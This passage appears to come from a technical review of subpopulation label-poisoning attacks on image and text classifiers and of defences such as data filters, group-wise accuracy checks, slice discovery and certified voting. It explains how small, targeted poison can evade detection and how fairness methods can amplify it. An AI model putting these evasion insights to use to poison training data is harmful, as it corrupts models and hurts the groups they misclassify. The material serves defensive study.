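Activation clustering removed all the poisoned images, yet accuracy on the target cluster was still 18.8 points below the clean model's. Jagielski and colleagues attribute this to the loss of so much training data. But accuracy outside the cluster fell by only 3.8 points, so the filter may have removed a particularly large share of the cluster's correctly labelled images. The researchers don't report which clean images it removed.

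The filters were even less effective on film reviews. With a fully retrained BERT at α = 2, activation clustering removed 31.1% of the training set, including 44.7% of the poison. Spectral signatures removed 15% of the training set and 13.3% of the poison, slightly less poison than deleting the same number of reviews at random would remove. TRIM reduced the damage by about 8% on this model and not at all when only BERT's last layers were retrained.

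None of the image tests used CIFAR-10 or a fully retrained VGG-16. Full retraining made the face classifier much easier to attack, so the published results leave out the case where a developer would most need a filter.

### When wrong labels are the majority

A loss filter can make an attack more damaging. Jagielski and colleagues illustrate this with logistic regression on artificial data in three groups of 20 points. The attacker adds 30 points with the wrong label to the second group, so its wrong labels outnumber its correct ones 30 to 20.

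A model trained on all 90 points tends to predict the wrong label in that group. The labels of the 30 poisoned points match these predictions, so their loss is low, while the labels of the 20 genuine points don't, so their loss is high. If TRIM drops the 30 points with the highest loss, it can easily drop all 20 genuine points from the second group and ten from elsewhere. The next model is then trained only on wrong labels in the second group and becomes more confident in them. This raises the loss on the genuine points further, so they are unlikely to return in a later round. SEVER failed on this dataset in a similar way.

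To find where the reversal happens, suppose that the model can't distinguish between members of the group and gives each label a probability equal to its share of the group's training labels. The cross-entropy loss on an image is then the negative logarithm of its label's share.

| α | Share of wrong labels | Loss on correctly labelled images | Loss on poisoned images | Images that a loss filter drops first |
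|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.41 | 1.10 | Poisoned |
| 1 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | No difference |
| 1.5 (the example above) | 60% | 0.92 | 0.51 | Correctly labelled |
| 2 | 67% | 1.10 | 0.41 | Correctly labelled |

The filter strengthens whichever label is ahead. It cannot identify the genuine label, for the same reason that learners relying only on a group's own labels cannot under the impossibility theorem.

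The face results fit this only partly. At α = 2, wrong labels outnumbered correct ones by two to one in every attacked cluster, yet TRIM made its two largest repairs at that setting. Correctly labelled faces outside the cluster probably kept the model from fully learning the wrong label. A 48-point drop in accuracy suggests that the model still classified many of the cluster's images correctly, so many poisoned images would have kept a high loss. Once TRIM had removed some of them, the next model would have found the rest easier to reject. How well a loss filter works depends on whether the model has learned the wrong label, and the share of wrong labels is only a rough guide to that.

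Research on ordinary labelling mistakes shows the same failure in photographs. A common way to find such mistakes is to stop training early and keep only the images whose labels match the model's predictions. This usually works because networks first learn what similar images have in common and memorise exceptions later. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) found in CIFAR-10 experiments that training accuracy on the mislabelled images fell at first and then rose until the network fitted them perfectly.

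In *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2023) found a case where early stopping fails. They divided CIFAR-10's aeroplanes into flying and landed ones and relabelled every landed aeroplane as an automobile, which made 2.7% of all the labels wrong. A ResNet-18 learned the wrong labels early in training, so the selection method kept the mislabelled images. With no correctly labelled landed aeroplanes left, nothing in the training data marked the mislabelled ones as exceptions. Relabelling a whole group is more extreme than adding poison to it, which leaves all the correct labels in place.

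Bai and colleagues trained a network on a version of CIFAR-100 in which 20% of the labels were wrong. The wrong labels did much less harm to the network's representation than to its final answers.

| Test accuracy | All labels correct | Errors spread at random | Errors concentrated in subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original last layer | 85.2% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| Last layer retrained on correct labels | 85.3% | 73.4% | 81.7% |

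Concentrated label errors lowered accuracy more than random ones, but retraining the last layer on correct labels recovered most of the lost accuracy. The network had evidently learned useful features for the mislabelled images even though it gave them the wrong class. A filter based on representations might therefore find a mislabelled group that a filter based on loss would leave in the data.

### How the choice of group affects detection

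An attacker with a fixed number of poisoned images can outnumber the correct labels in a small group but not in a large one. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran what seems to be the only later test of a filter on a subpopulation attack, and they chose a very large group. Their dataset, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training images of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. They added poisoned images equal to 2% of the training set, each showing a land bird on land with the label "water bird".

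Land birds on land make up about 72% of the dataset, so the poisoning rate was only about 0.03. The researchers used EPIc, a filter that repeatedly removes training images whose gradients are isolated from those of other images. It removed nearly all the poisoned images, along with most of the water birds on land, the rarest legitimate group.

They also tested Just Train Twice, a method meant to help rare groups. It starts by flagging the training images that a first model misclassifies. It flagged 98.2% of the poisoned images and only 4.8% of images from the two common groups. Including the rare groups, that is between three and four clean images flagged for each poisoned one, far fewer than the 44 that activation clustering discarded on UTKFace.

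These good detection rates come from an attack that did almost no harm. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues stopped Just Train Twice from giving the poison extra weight, accuracy on the target group fell by only 0.8%. On CelebA, with ordinary training and no filter, up to 2% poison never reduced that accuracy by more than 0.3%. About 96 wrong labels among about 3,450 correct ones are easy to find because the model doesn't learn them. If the same 96 images had targeted the rarest group, which has fewer than 60 members, they would have outnumbered its correct labels. EPIc might then have missed them, because many similar poisoned images would no longer have isolated gradients, but nobody seems to have tested this.

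Small attacks are also difficult for spectral signatures. If a share ε of the images with a given label are poisoned, and their average representation is a distance d from that of the clean images, the poison adds

ε(1 − ε)d²

to the variance along the line between the two averages. In the UTKFace test, 40 poisoned images among roughly 3,500 with the same label would make ε about 1.1%. For this term alone to exceed the natural variance along the main direction, d would have to be more than nine times the natural standard deviation. Otherwise, the main direction may reflect an ordinary difference such as lighting or age, and the filter will remove unusual clean faces.

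Poisoned images from a compact group may be easier to find, because they lie close together under a label that doesn't match them and may form a separate cluster within it. This probably helped activation clustering find every poisoned face. Dividing each label's images into more than two clusters might isolate the poison without discarding a quarter of the data, but the developer would still have to decide which of the small clusters were poisoned.

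### Whether low-confidence groups hide poison better

Flipped labels should stand out much less in a group where the model was already unsure. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct label a probability p and has not yet learned from the poison. An image with a flipped label then has a loss of −ln(1 − p), which is 3.91 in a group where p is 0.98 but only 0.92 where p is 0.60.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues prove that if there is too little poison for the model to fit it well, flipped labels from the group that is easiest for the model receive a lower average probability than the labels of any legitimate group. They extend this to individual images, but only when probabilities vary little within each group. For example, if the average probabilities for a legitimate group and the poison differ by 0.5, the standard deviation within each group must be below about 0.06 to guarantee that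 a legitimate image has a lower loss than a poisoned one at least 90% of the time.

One of their backdoor experiments gives some indirect evidence. They took the images for the poison from different CelebA groups and trained with Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to images that its first model misclassifies. The attack succeeded 97.7% of the time with images from the easiest group, whose average loss was 0.07, and 0.1% of the time with images of blond men, whose average loss was 1.90. The first model probably tended to classify blond men as "not blond", so the flipped labels would have matched its predictions and the poisoned images would have received no extra weight. But the experiment measured the success of the attack, not detection, and the poisoned images also carried a trigger.

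Both the argument and the theorem assume that the model has not learned the wrong labels. On a fully retrained VGG-16, poisoning did more damage to high-confidence clusters than to low-confidence ones. Once the model has learned the poison in a high-confidence cluster, the poisoned images have a low loss too. The choice of wrong label also matters when there are more than two classes. Jagielski and colleagues use the label with the highest loss, so the poisoned images would stand out at first even in a low-confidence group.

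Poisoned images may be harder to detect in low-confidence groups, whether or not those groups are easier to attack, but this is a conjecture. No published test seems to compare detection rates for subpopulation attacks on low-confidence and high-confidence groups.

### Defences that nobody has tested on this attack

As of October 2026, five defences seem to have no published tests against subpopulation attacks: nearest-neighbour label checks, NoiseCluster, label audits designed for backdoors, adversarial training against wrong labels, and certified defences. Their mechanisms give some indication of how they might perform.

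An eCampusOntario textbook describes a nearest-neighbour check that Paudice and colleagues proposed in 2018. The check finds each training image's nearest neighbours and replaces the image's label if a large enough share of them have the same different label. In an isolated group at α = 2, about two-thirds of the neighbours have the wrong label. With a threshold of 60%, the check would tend to change the correct labels to the wrong one, completing the attack. If the group lies among many more images from outside it with the same correct label, wrong labels are a small minority there and the check should correct most of the poisoned labels. It would therefore work best on groups that are already hard to attack.

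Bai and colleagues designed NoiseCluster for groups in which most labels are wrong. It trains the network longer than usual, reduces its representations to two dimensions and clusters the images within each class by density. It treats the largest cluster in each class as correctly labelled and gives every other cluster the label of the class with the most similar images nearby. On CIFAR-100 and a real clothing dataset, it outperformed earlier methods for learning from wrong labels.

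Unlike relabelling a whole subclass, a subpopulation attack leaves the group's correctly labelled images in the training set. These images may also form a small cluster within their class. The nearest images with another label could then be the poison, and NoiseCluster might give the correct images the wrong label.

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) is about auditing training labels for backdoors that an attacker creates by changing only the labels. If a developer audited the labels using a model that had never been trained on the suspect data, the poison couldn't alter the model's representations. But comparing an image's label with those of its neighbours could still favour the wrong label if most of the neighbours were poisoned. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) instead trains the model to withstand deliberately flipped labels.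 Its experiments include film reviews.

Certified defences prove that an attack below a certain size can't change a prediction. Partition-based defences do this by dividing the training data into separate parts, training a model on each and taking a majority vote. Each added image enters only one part, so r poisoned images can change at most r votes. Each changed vote can take one from the leading label and give one to its rival. The prediction is therefore safe if

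votes for the leading label − votes for the runner-up > 2r.

With 250 parts, the 40 poisoned images in the UTKFace attack could reduce a lead by at most 80 votes. An image that received 180 votes for one gender and 70 for the other would be safe, but one with a 150 to 100 split would have no guarantee. Images from low-confidence groups would probably have closer votes and therefore less protection. The guarantee depends only on the number of poisoned images, so placing them in a compact group doesn't weaken it.

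The guarantee would greatly reduce accuracy, since each of the 250 models would train on only about 28 faces. Most of the models would train on no images from a 40-image group and would have to classify its members by their resemblance to other people. Larger groups need more poisoned images, and the number quickly exceeds what the vote can withstand. Attacking a CIFAR-10 group of 121 images at α = 2 would add 242 poisoned images, and no vote among 250 models could guarantee a prediction against that many.

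*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, a 2025 paper cited in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, is about changes to the labels of existing training data. Such a certificate would suit attacks that flip existing labels, like those of Gupta and colleagues, better than attacks that add new images.

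## Checking the trained model group by group

A developer can also look for an attack after training by measuring the model's accuracy on each kind of image separately. This check looks for the errors that poisoned images cause, so it doesn't have to find the images themselves, as a data filter does. The errors are obvious once the developer tests the right group, but there may be hundreds of possible groups.

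### Overall accuracy and group accuracy

Suppose the target group makes up 1% of a 10,000-image test set, and the clean model is 86% accurate both inside and outside the group. Suppose also that poisoning lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points inside the group and 1.3 outside it, close to the average losses that Jagielski and colleagues report for VGG-16's five worst-hit CIFAR-10 clusters at α = 1.

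| | Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | New errors | Effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target group | 100 | 86% | 26% | 60 | −0.6 points |
| Everything else | 9,900 | 86% | 84.7% | 129 | −1.3 points |
| All images | 10,000 | 86% | 84.1% | 189 | −1.9 points |

As in the earlier CIFAR-10 results, most of the drop in overall accuracy comes from outside the group. The developer usually has no clean model for comparison and sees only that the model is 84.1% accurate.

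Twenty labelled images from the group would be enough to reveal the problem. The model would get about 17 of them right before the attack and about 5 after it. If the developer treats 11 or fewer correct answers as a warning, the test would wrongly flag an unharmed group about once in 1,250 tries and miss the attacked group about once in 730.

Detecting smaller drops in accuracy takes more images. VGG-16's accuracy fell by only about 16 points on clusters chosen with ResNet-50. If accuracy fell from 86% to 71%, the 20-image test would detect the drop only about 9% of the time. If the developer instead tested 100 images and treated 78 or fewer correct answers as a warning, they would catch about 95% of such attacks and wrongly suspect about 2% of unharmed groups.

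Real groups also differ in accuracy without any attack. An unharmed group on which the model is 66% accurate would fail the 20-image test about one time in five. Some natural failures are much worse. In one CelebA experiment by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, an ordinary model was only 43.3% accurate on its worst group, although the small amount of poison in the training data lowered accuracy on the attack's target by just 0.1%. As with the chest X-ray models, low accuracy on a group doesn't prove an attack, but the model still needs fixing.

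### Annotated validation sets

Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a developer could detect a subpopulation attack with a diverse, carefully annotated validation set, a defense their impossibility theorem doesn't rule out. They add that the developer would have to know which groups an attacker might target.

The validation labels must come from a source that the attacker can't reach. If the developer instead sets aside a random part of the poisoned data and α = 2, two-thirds of the group's validation labels are wrong, and a model that has learned the wrong label agrees with many of them. In a task with two classes, a model that is really 26% accurate on the group would appear to be about 58% accurate.

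Rare groups also take a lot of work to cover. A developer who draws images at random needs about 2,000 of them to get 20 from a group that makes up 1% of the data. Combining attributes multiplies the number of groups. At 20 images per group, the 20 combinations of race and age in UTKFace would need 400 images, and the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no attributes would need more than 20,000.

Even a sensible list of groups can be too coarse. *CB-SLICE* examines a model trained on Waterbirds that correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water backgrounds, so that group looks only slightly weak. One cluster of errors consisted of land birds that the model had wrongly judged to be medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are water birds, so the mistake about size led to a mistake about class. An attacker could likewise target only part of an annotated group. If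 the attacked images made up a fifth of the group, the fall in their accuracy from 86% to 26% would lower the whole group's accuracy only to 74%.

### Listing groups with the attacker's methods

A developer can use FeatureMatch and ClusterMatch to list groups for testing. With ClusterMatch, the developer clusters the representations of trusted validation images and measures accuracy on each cluster. Splitting the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into 100 clusters would put an average of 100 images in each, enough to detect fairly small drops in accuracy in a typical cluster.

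The developer also has the victim model, which the attacker has to approximate with a surrogate. But poisoning may have changed the model's representations. If the model has learned to classify some frogs as trucks, its representations of those frogs may be close to those of trucks. Clustering could then group them with correctly classified trucks, making the errors hard to notice. Clustering the images of each true class separately should avoid this, because the misclassified frogs would then be separate from the other frogs. The developer could also repeat the clustering with a public model that was not trained on the poisoned data.

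Neither approach guarantees that the developer's clusters will match the attacker's. If the attacked images fill only half of a cluster, its accuracy falls to 56%, which is still easy to notice. If they are scattered over many clusters, every cluster may look normal.

### Searching for errors directly

Slice discovery methods also look for groups, but use the model's mistakes to guide the search. They need a separate labelled validation set because a network usually fits its training data too well to make informative mistakes there. Poisoning is another reason to use separate data, since the training labels for the attacked group may be wrong.

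*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* proposes a method called MCSD. It links each validation image to its nearest neighbours in a pretrained model's representation, then gives each image i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 so as to maximise

Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ.

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on image i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is among image i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The first sum favours images the model gets badly wrong, and the second favours images that are neighbours of one another. λ sets the balance between them. The developer caps the total weight at a fixed share of the dataset, and the images with the highest weights form the group. The developer then removes that group and repeats the search to find the next one.

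Researchers test such methods on models with known failing groups to see whether the methods recover them. The usual measure, precision@10, is the share of the ten images most typical of a discovered group that belong to the true group. On dcbench, a benchmark for slice discovery, MCSD scored 60.6% for groups with noisy labels, the type closest to label flipping. An earlier method, Domino, scored 51.7%, and two others scored 43.2% and 29.4%.

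*CB-SLICE* compares methods on four image datasets, each with two known failing groups. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors, and MNIST-Sum contains pairs of handwritten digits for the model to add.

| Precision@10 | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 53% | 61% | 75% | 44% |
| GEORGE | 34% | 55% | 64% | 33% |
| HiBug2 | 25% | 60% | 40% | 55% |
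| Spotlight | 5% | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| k-means | 5% | 20% | 12% | 5% |
| CB-SLICE (on a different kind of model) | 83% | 84% | 91% | 100% |

The methods in the first five rows work on ordinary networks. CB-SLICE works only on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can name, such as wing colour, and then use those concepts to predict the class. Training one normally requires concept labels, such as the 112 bird-part annotations used for Waterbirds. A developer who trained one just to look for errors would also be testing a different model from the one in use.

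These scores make recovery look easier than it would be in practice. Precision@10 compares each true group with the discovered group that best matches it, but a developer who doesn't know the true group can't identify that match. The top ten images can also be unrepresentative of the discovered group. On Waterbirds, Domino's best matches scored 53% on their top ten images, but on average only 5% of all the images in those discovered groups belonged to the true groups.

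The poor results for k-means aren't a reason to avoid ClusterMatch. The comparison limited k-means to between 2 and 20 clusters, with the number chosen by silhouette score. With so few clusters, a small failing group can easily be absorbed into a larger one. *CB-SLICE* attributes the low scores to k-means grouping images only by similarity and ignoring the model's errors.

Its own method clusters only the images that the model misclassifies, which could also help detect poisoning. In the example above, the target group is 1% of the test set and accounts for 14 of the clean model's 1,400 errors. After the attack, it accounts for 74 of 1,589 errors, or nearly 5%, so it is almost five times as common among the errors as in the whole test set.

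The wrong labels could provide another clue. To decide which groups a developer should look at first, CB-SLICE gives higher priority to groups whose members are close together and receive the same wrong answer. It measures agreement on the wrong answer as

1 − H / log L,

where H is the entropy of the wrong answers and L is the number of classes. The result is 1 if all the errors go to one class and 0 if they are spread evenly over all the classes. Label flipping gives all the poison for a group the same label, so the resulting errors should score close to 1. The measure helps much less with two classes, where every misclassified man is labelled a woman whether or not anyone has poisoned the data.

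*DEXTER* (2025) finds descriptions of groups without using training data. It searches for words that strongly activate a class in the model, then uses CLIP to find images that match those words. It outperformed earlier methods on the worst CelebA group and was comparable to them on Waterbirds. Neither dataset was poisoned, and the other image tests described here also used natural or built-in biases rather than groups chosen by an attacker.

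### When the attacked class isn't part of the task

A validation set can't reveal errors on kinds of images it doesn't contain. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, describe an attack that exploits this. The attacker adds training images of a class outside the task and labels them as one of the task's classes. This could teach an access control system to accept someone it should treat as a stranger.

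Yang and colleagues tested the attack by removing one of CIFAR-10's ten classes from the task and relabelling all its training images as one of the other nine. They trained a model for each of the 90 possible pairs of classes, and did the same with ten classes from TinyImageNet.

| | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-class images given the attacker's label | 93.4% | 77.2% |
| Accuracy on known classes, attacked models | 93.0% | 72.6% |
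| Accuracy on known classes, clean models | 93.5% | 74.0% |

A clean model also has to give the hidden images one of its nine labels, and some would match the attacker's choice by chance. Averaged over all 90 pairs, this would happen exactly one time in nine, or 11.1%, so the attack accounts for most of the success rate. The attack also uses far more poison than most subpopulation attacks. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the attacker adds 5,000 poisoned images to 45,000 clean ones, equal to 11% of the clean set. The training set has no correctly labelled images of the hidden class to counteract them.

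Yang and colleagues propose a way to detect the attack from the trained model and 30 clean images of each known class. For each class k, they identify the features that the model relies on to recognise it and calculate their average, μ_k. They then start from random images and adjust the pixels to minimise

(1/K) Σ_k max(0, cos(h(z), μ_k)) + βH(z),

where K is the number of known classes, h(z) is the model's representation of the image z, H(z) is the entropy of its predictions, and β sets the weight of the second term. The first term falls as the image's representation becomes less like every known class, and the second falls as the model becomes more certain of its answer. A clean model should rarely be confident about an image that resembles none of its classes. An attacked model may be, because it has learned the hidden class as part of a known one.

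The search starts from 64 random images and keeps those that the model classifies with high confidence after adjustment. If one of them is sufficiently unlike all the known classes, the method reports an attack and identifies the class the model assigned to that image as the attacker's label. The adjusted images can also give clues about the hidden class. On CIFAR-10, some showed aeroplane-like cross shapes or frog-like green textures.

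The method had an AUROC of 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on TinyImageNet, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of attacked and clean models. Two backdoor detectors did much worse, scoring 0.60 and 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.36 and 0.60 on TinyImageNet. Yang and colleagues counted an attack as detected only if the method also identified the right class.

The paper reports AUROC but not how many attacks the method catches at a given false-alarm rate. Each dataset had only ten clean models, so one false alarm would change the measured false-alarm rate by ten percentage points. The results are encouraging evidence that a hidden class leaves traces in the model, but they don't establish how reliable an alarm would be.

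The same search would probably miss an ordinary subpopulation attack. If an attacker makes a model classify some frogs as trucks, those frogs may still share many features with other frogs. The search avoids images that resemble any known class, so it would avoid the misclassified frogs. Yang and colleagues tested only hidden classes.

### When helping small groups helps the attacker

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues show that some methods designed to improve a model's accuracy on weak groups can strengthen poison, while a defence that removes poison can further reduce accuracy on small groups. Both kinds of method look for training images that are hard for the model to learn, and a small number of poisoned images can look just like a small legitimate group.

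Two methods for improving a model's accuracy on small groups were tested. Just Train Twice trains a first model, repeats the training images it misclassifies (100 times on Waterbirds and 50 times on CelebA), and then trains a second model. GEORGE clusters the representations of each class and gives more weight to clusters on which the model does badly. In the Waterbirds subpopulation attack, Just Train Twice flagged for repetition 94.6% of the rarest group, water birds on land, and a slightly larger share of the poisoned images.

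The researchers used the same subpopulation attack on Waterbirds as in their test of EPIc, with poison equal to 2% of the training set. The backdoor attack and the targeted gradient-matching attack each poisoned 1%. The table compares the normal methods with versions that the researchers prevented from giving the poison extra weight.

| Attack | Method and dataset | Attack success, normal | Attack success, poison not amplified | Worst-group accuracy, normal | Worst-group accuracy, poison not amplified |
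|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation | Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | 31.4% | 0.8% | 61.6% | 82.3% |
| Backdoor | Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | 20.4% | 0.5% | 78.0% | 81.4% |
| Backdoor | Just Train Twice, CelebA | 97.7% | 0.3% | 79.3% | 79.2% |
| Backdoor | GEORGE, Waterbirds | 15.8% | 0.4% | 77.3% | 79.3% |
| Gradient matching | Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | 20.0% | 13.3% | 76.1% | 75.9% |

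Success for the subpopulation attack is the relative drop in accuracy on the target group. For the backdoor, it is the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassifies once the trigger is added. The gradient matching result is weak evidence of amplification, because each of the three runs had only five targets and the difference is one image in one run.

Repetition explains the effect on the subpopulation attack. At first, fewer than 3% of the target group's labels were wrong, but Just Train Twice turned about 96 poisoned images into roughly 9,400 copies. It also repeated some of the correctly labelled images. Even so, if it flagged the target group at the 4.8% average rate for common groups, about a third of the group's labels would then be wrong.

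This attack would be easy to notice because overall accuracy fell from 90.8% to 66.0%. The backdoor on CelebA would be hard to notice. It worked almost every time, but overall accuracy fell by only one point and accuracy on the worst group barely changed, so checking accuracy by group wouldn't reveal it unless the test images contained the trigger.

How much Just Train Twice helps the attacker depends on the amount of poison. This table shows the subpopulation attack on CelebA.

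| Poison as a share of the training set | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, Just Train Twice | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 43.3% | 82.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 41.1% | 83.3% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 14.1% | 45.0% | 77.9% |
| 2% | 0.3% | 46.8% | 45.6% | 48.2% |

At 0.5% poison, the method doubled accuracy on the worst group, with a fairly small loss of accuracy on the attacker's target. At 2%, accuracy on the target fell by nearly half and accuracy on the worst group barely improved. A developer who expects little poison may reasonably accept the risk if they also check accuracy on the common groups.

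Annotating the groups in the training data might not solve the problem. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues define a group by its class label and background, so a land bird on land that is labeled "water bird" counts as a water bird on land. In this attack, the rarest group would contain more poisoned images than genuine ones, and any method that gave the group extra weight would give it to the poisoned images too.

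Poisoning defences can lower accuracy on rare groups by removing their images from the training data. On a backdoored training set made from a tenth of CelebA, the filter EPIc kept the attack's success rate at 0.1%, but accuracy on the worst group was only 40.5%. Preventing EPIc from removing any images of the rarest group raised worst-group accuracy to 54.8%, and the attack still succeeded only 0.3% of the time. Overall accuracy was about 94% in both cases, so the harm was visible only in the group-level results. In the Waterbirds subpopulation attack, the same protection raised worst-group accuracy from 55.3% to 59.1%, a difference small enough to be variation between runs.

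Defences for federated learning had a similar effect. One uses the median of participants' updates instead of the average, which reduces the influence of unusual updates. It lowered accuracy on the worst group by 23.7 points but barely changed overall accuracy.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also tried combining the two approaches on Waterbirds with a backdoor. They used EPIc to identify likely poison and stopped Just Train Twice from repeating those images. Bringing the attack's success rate below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points, because EPIc also identified many genuine images from the rarest group as poison. With a perfect list of the poisoned images, the combination kept worst-group accuracy above 80% and the attack's success rate below 1%.

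They suggest that defences which compare the training data with a small set of trusted images might avoid the conflict if that set contained enough examples of every group. They did not test this and warn that such a set may be hard to assemble. A random sample of 1,000 Waterbirds training images would include only about 12 water birds on land, so the developer would have to search for more and check each label.
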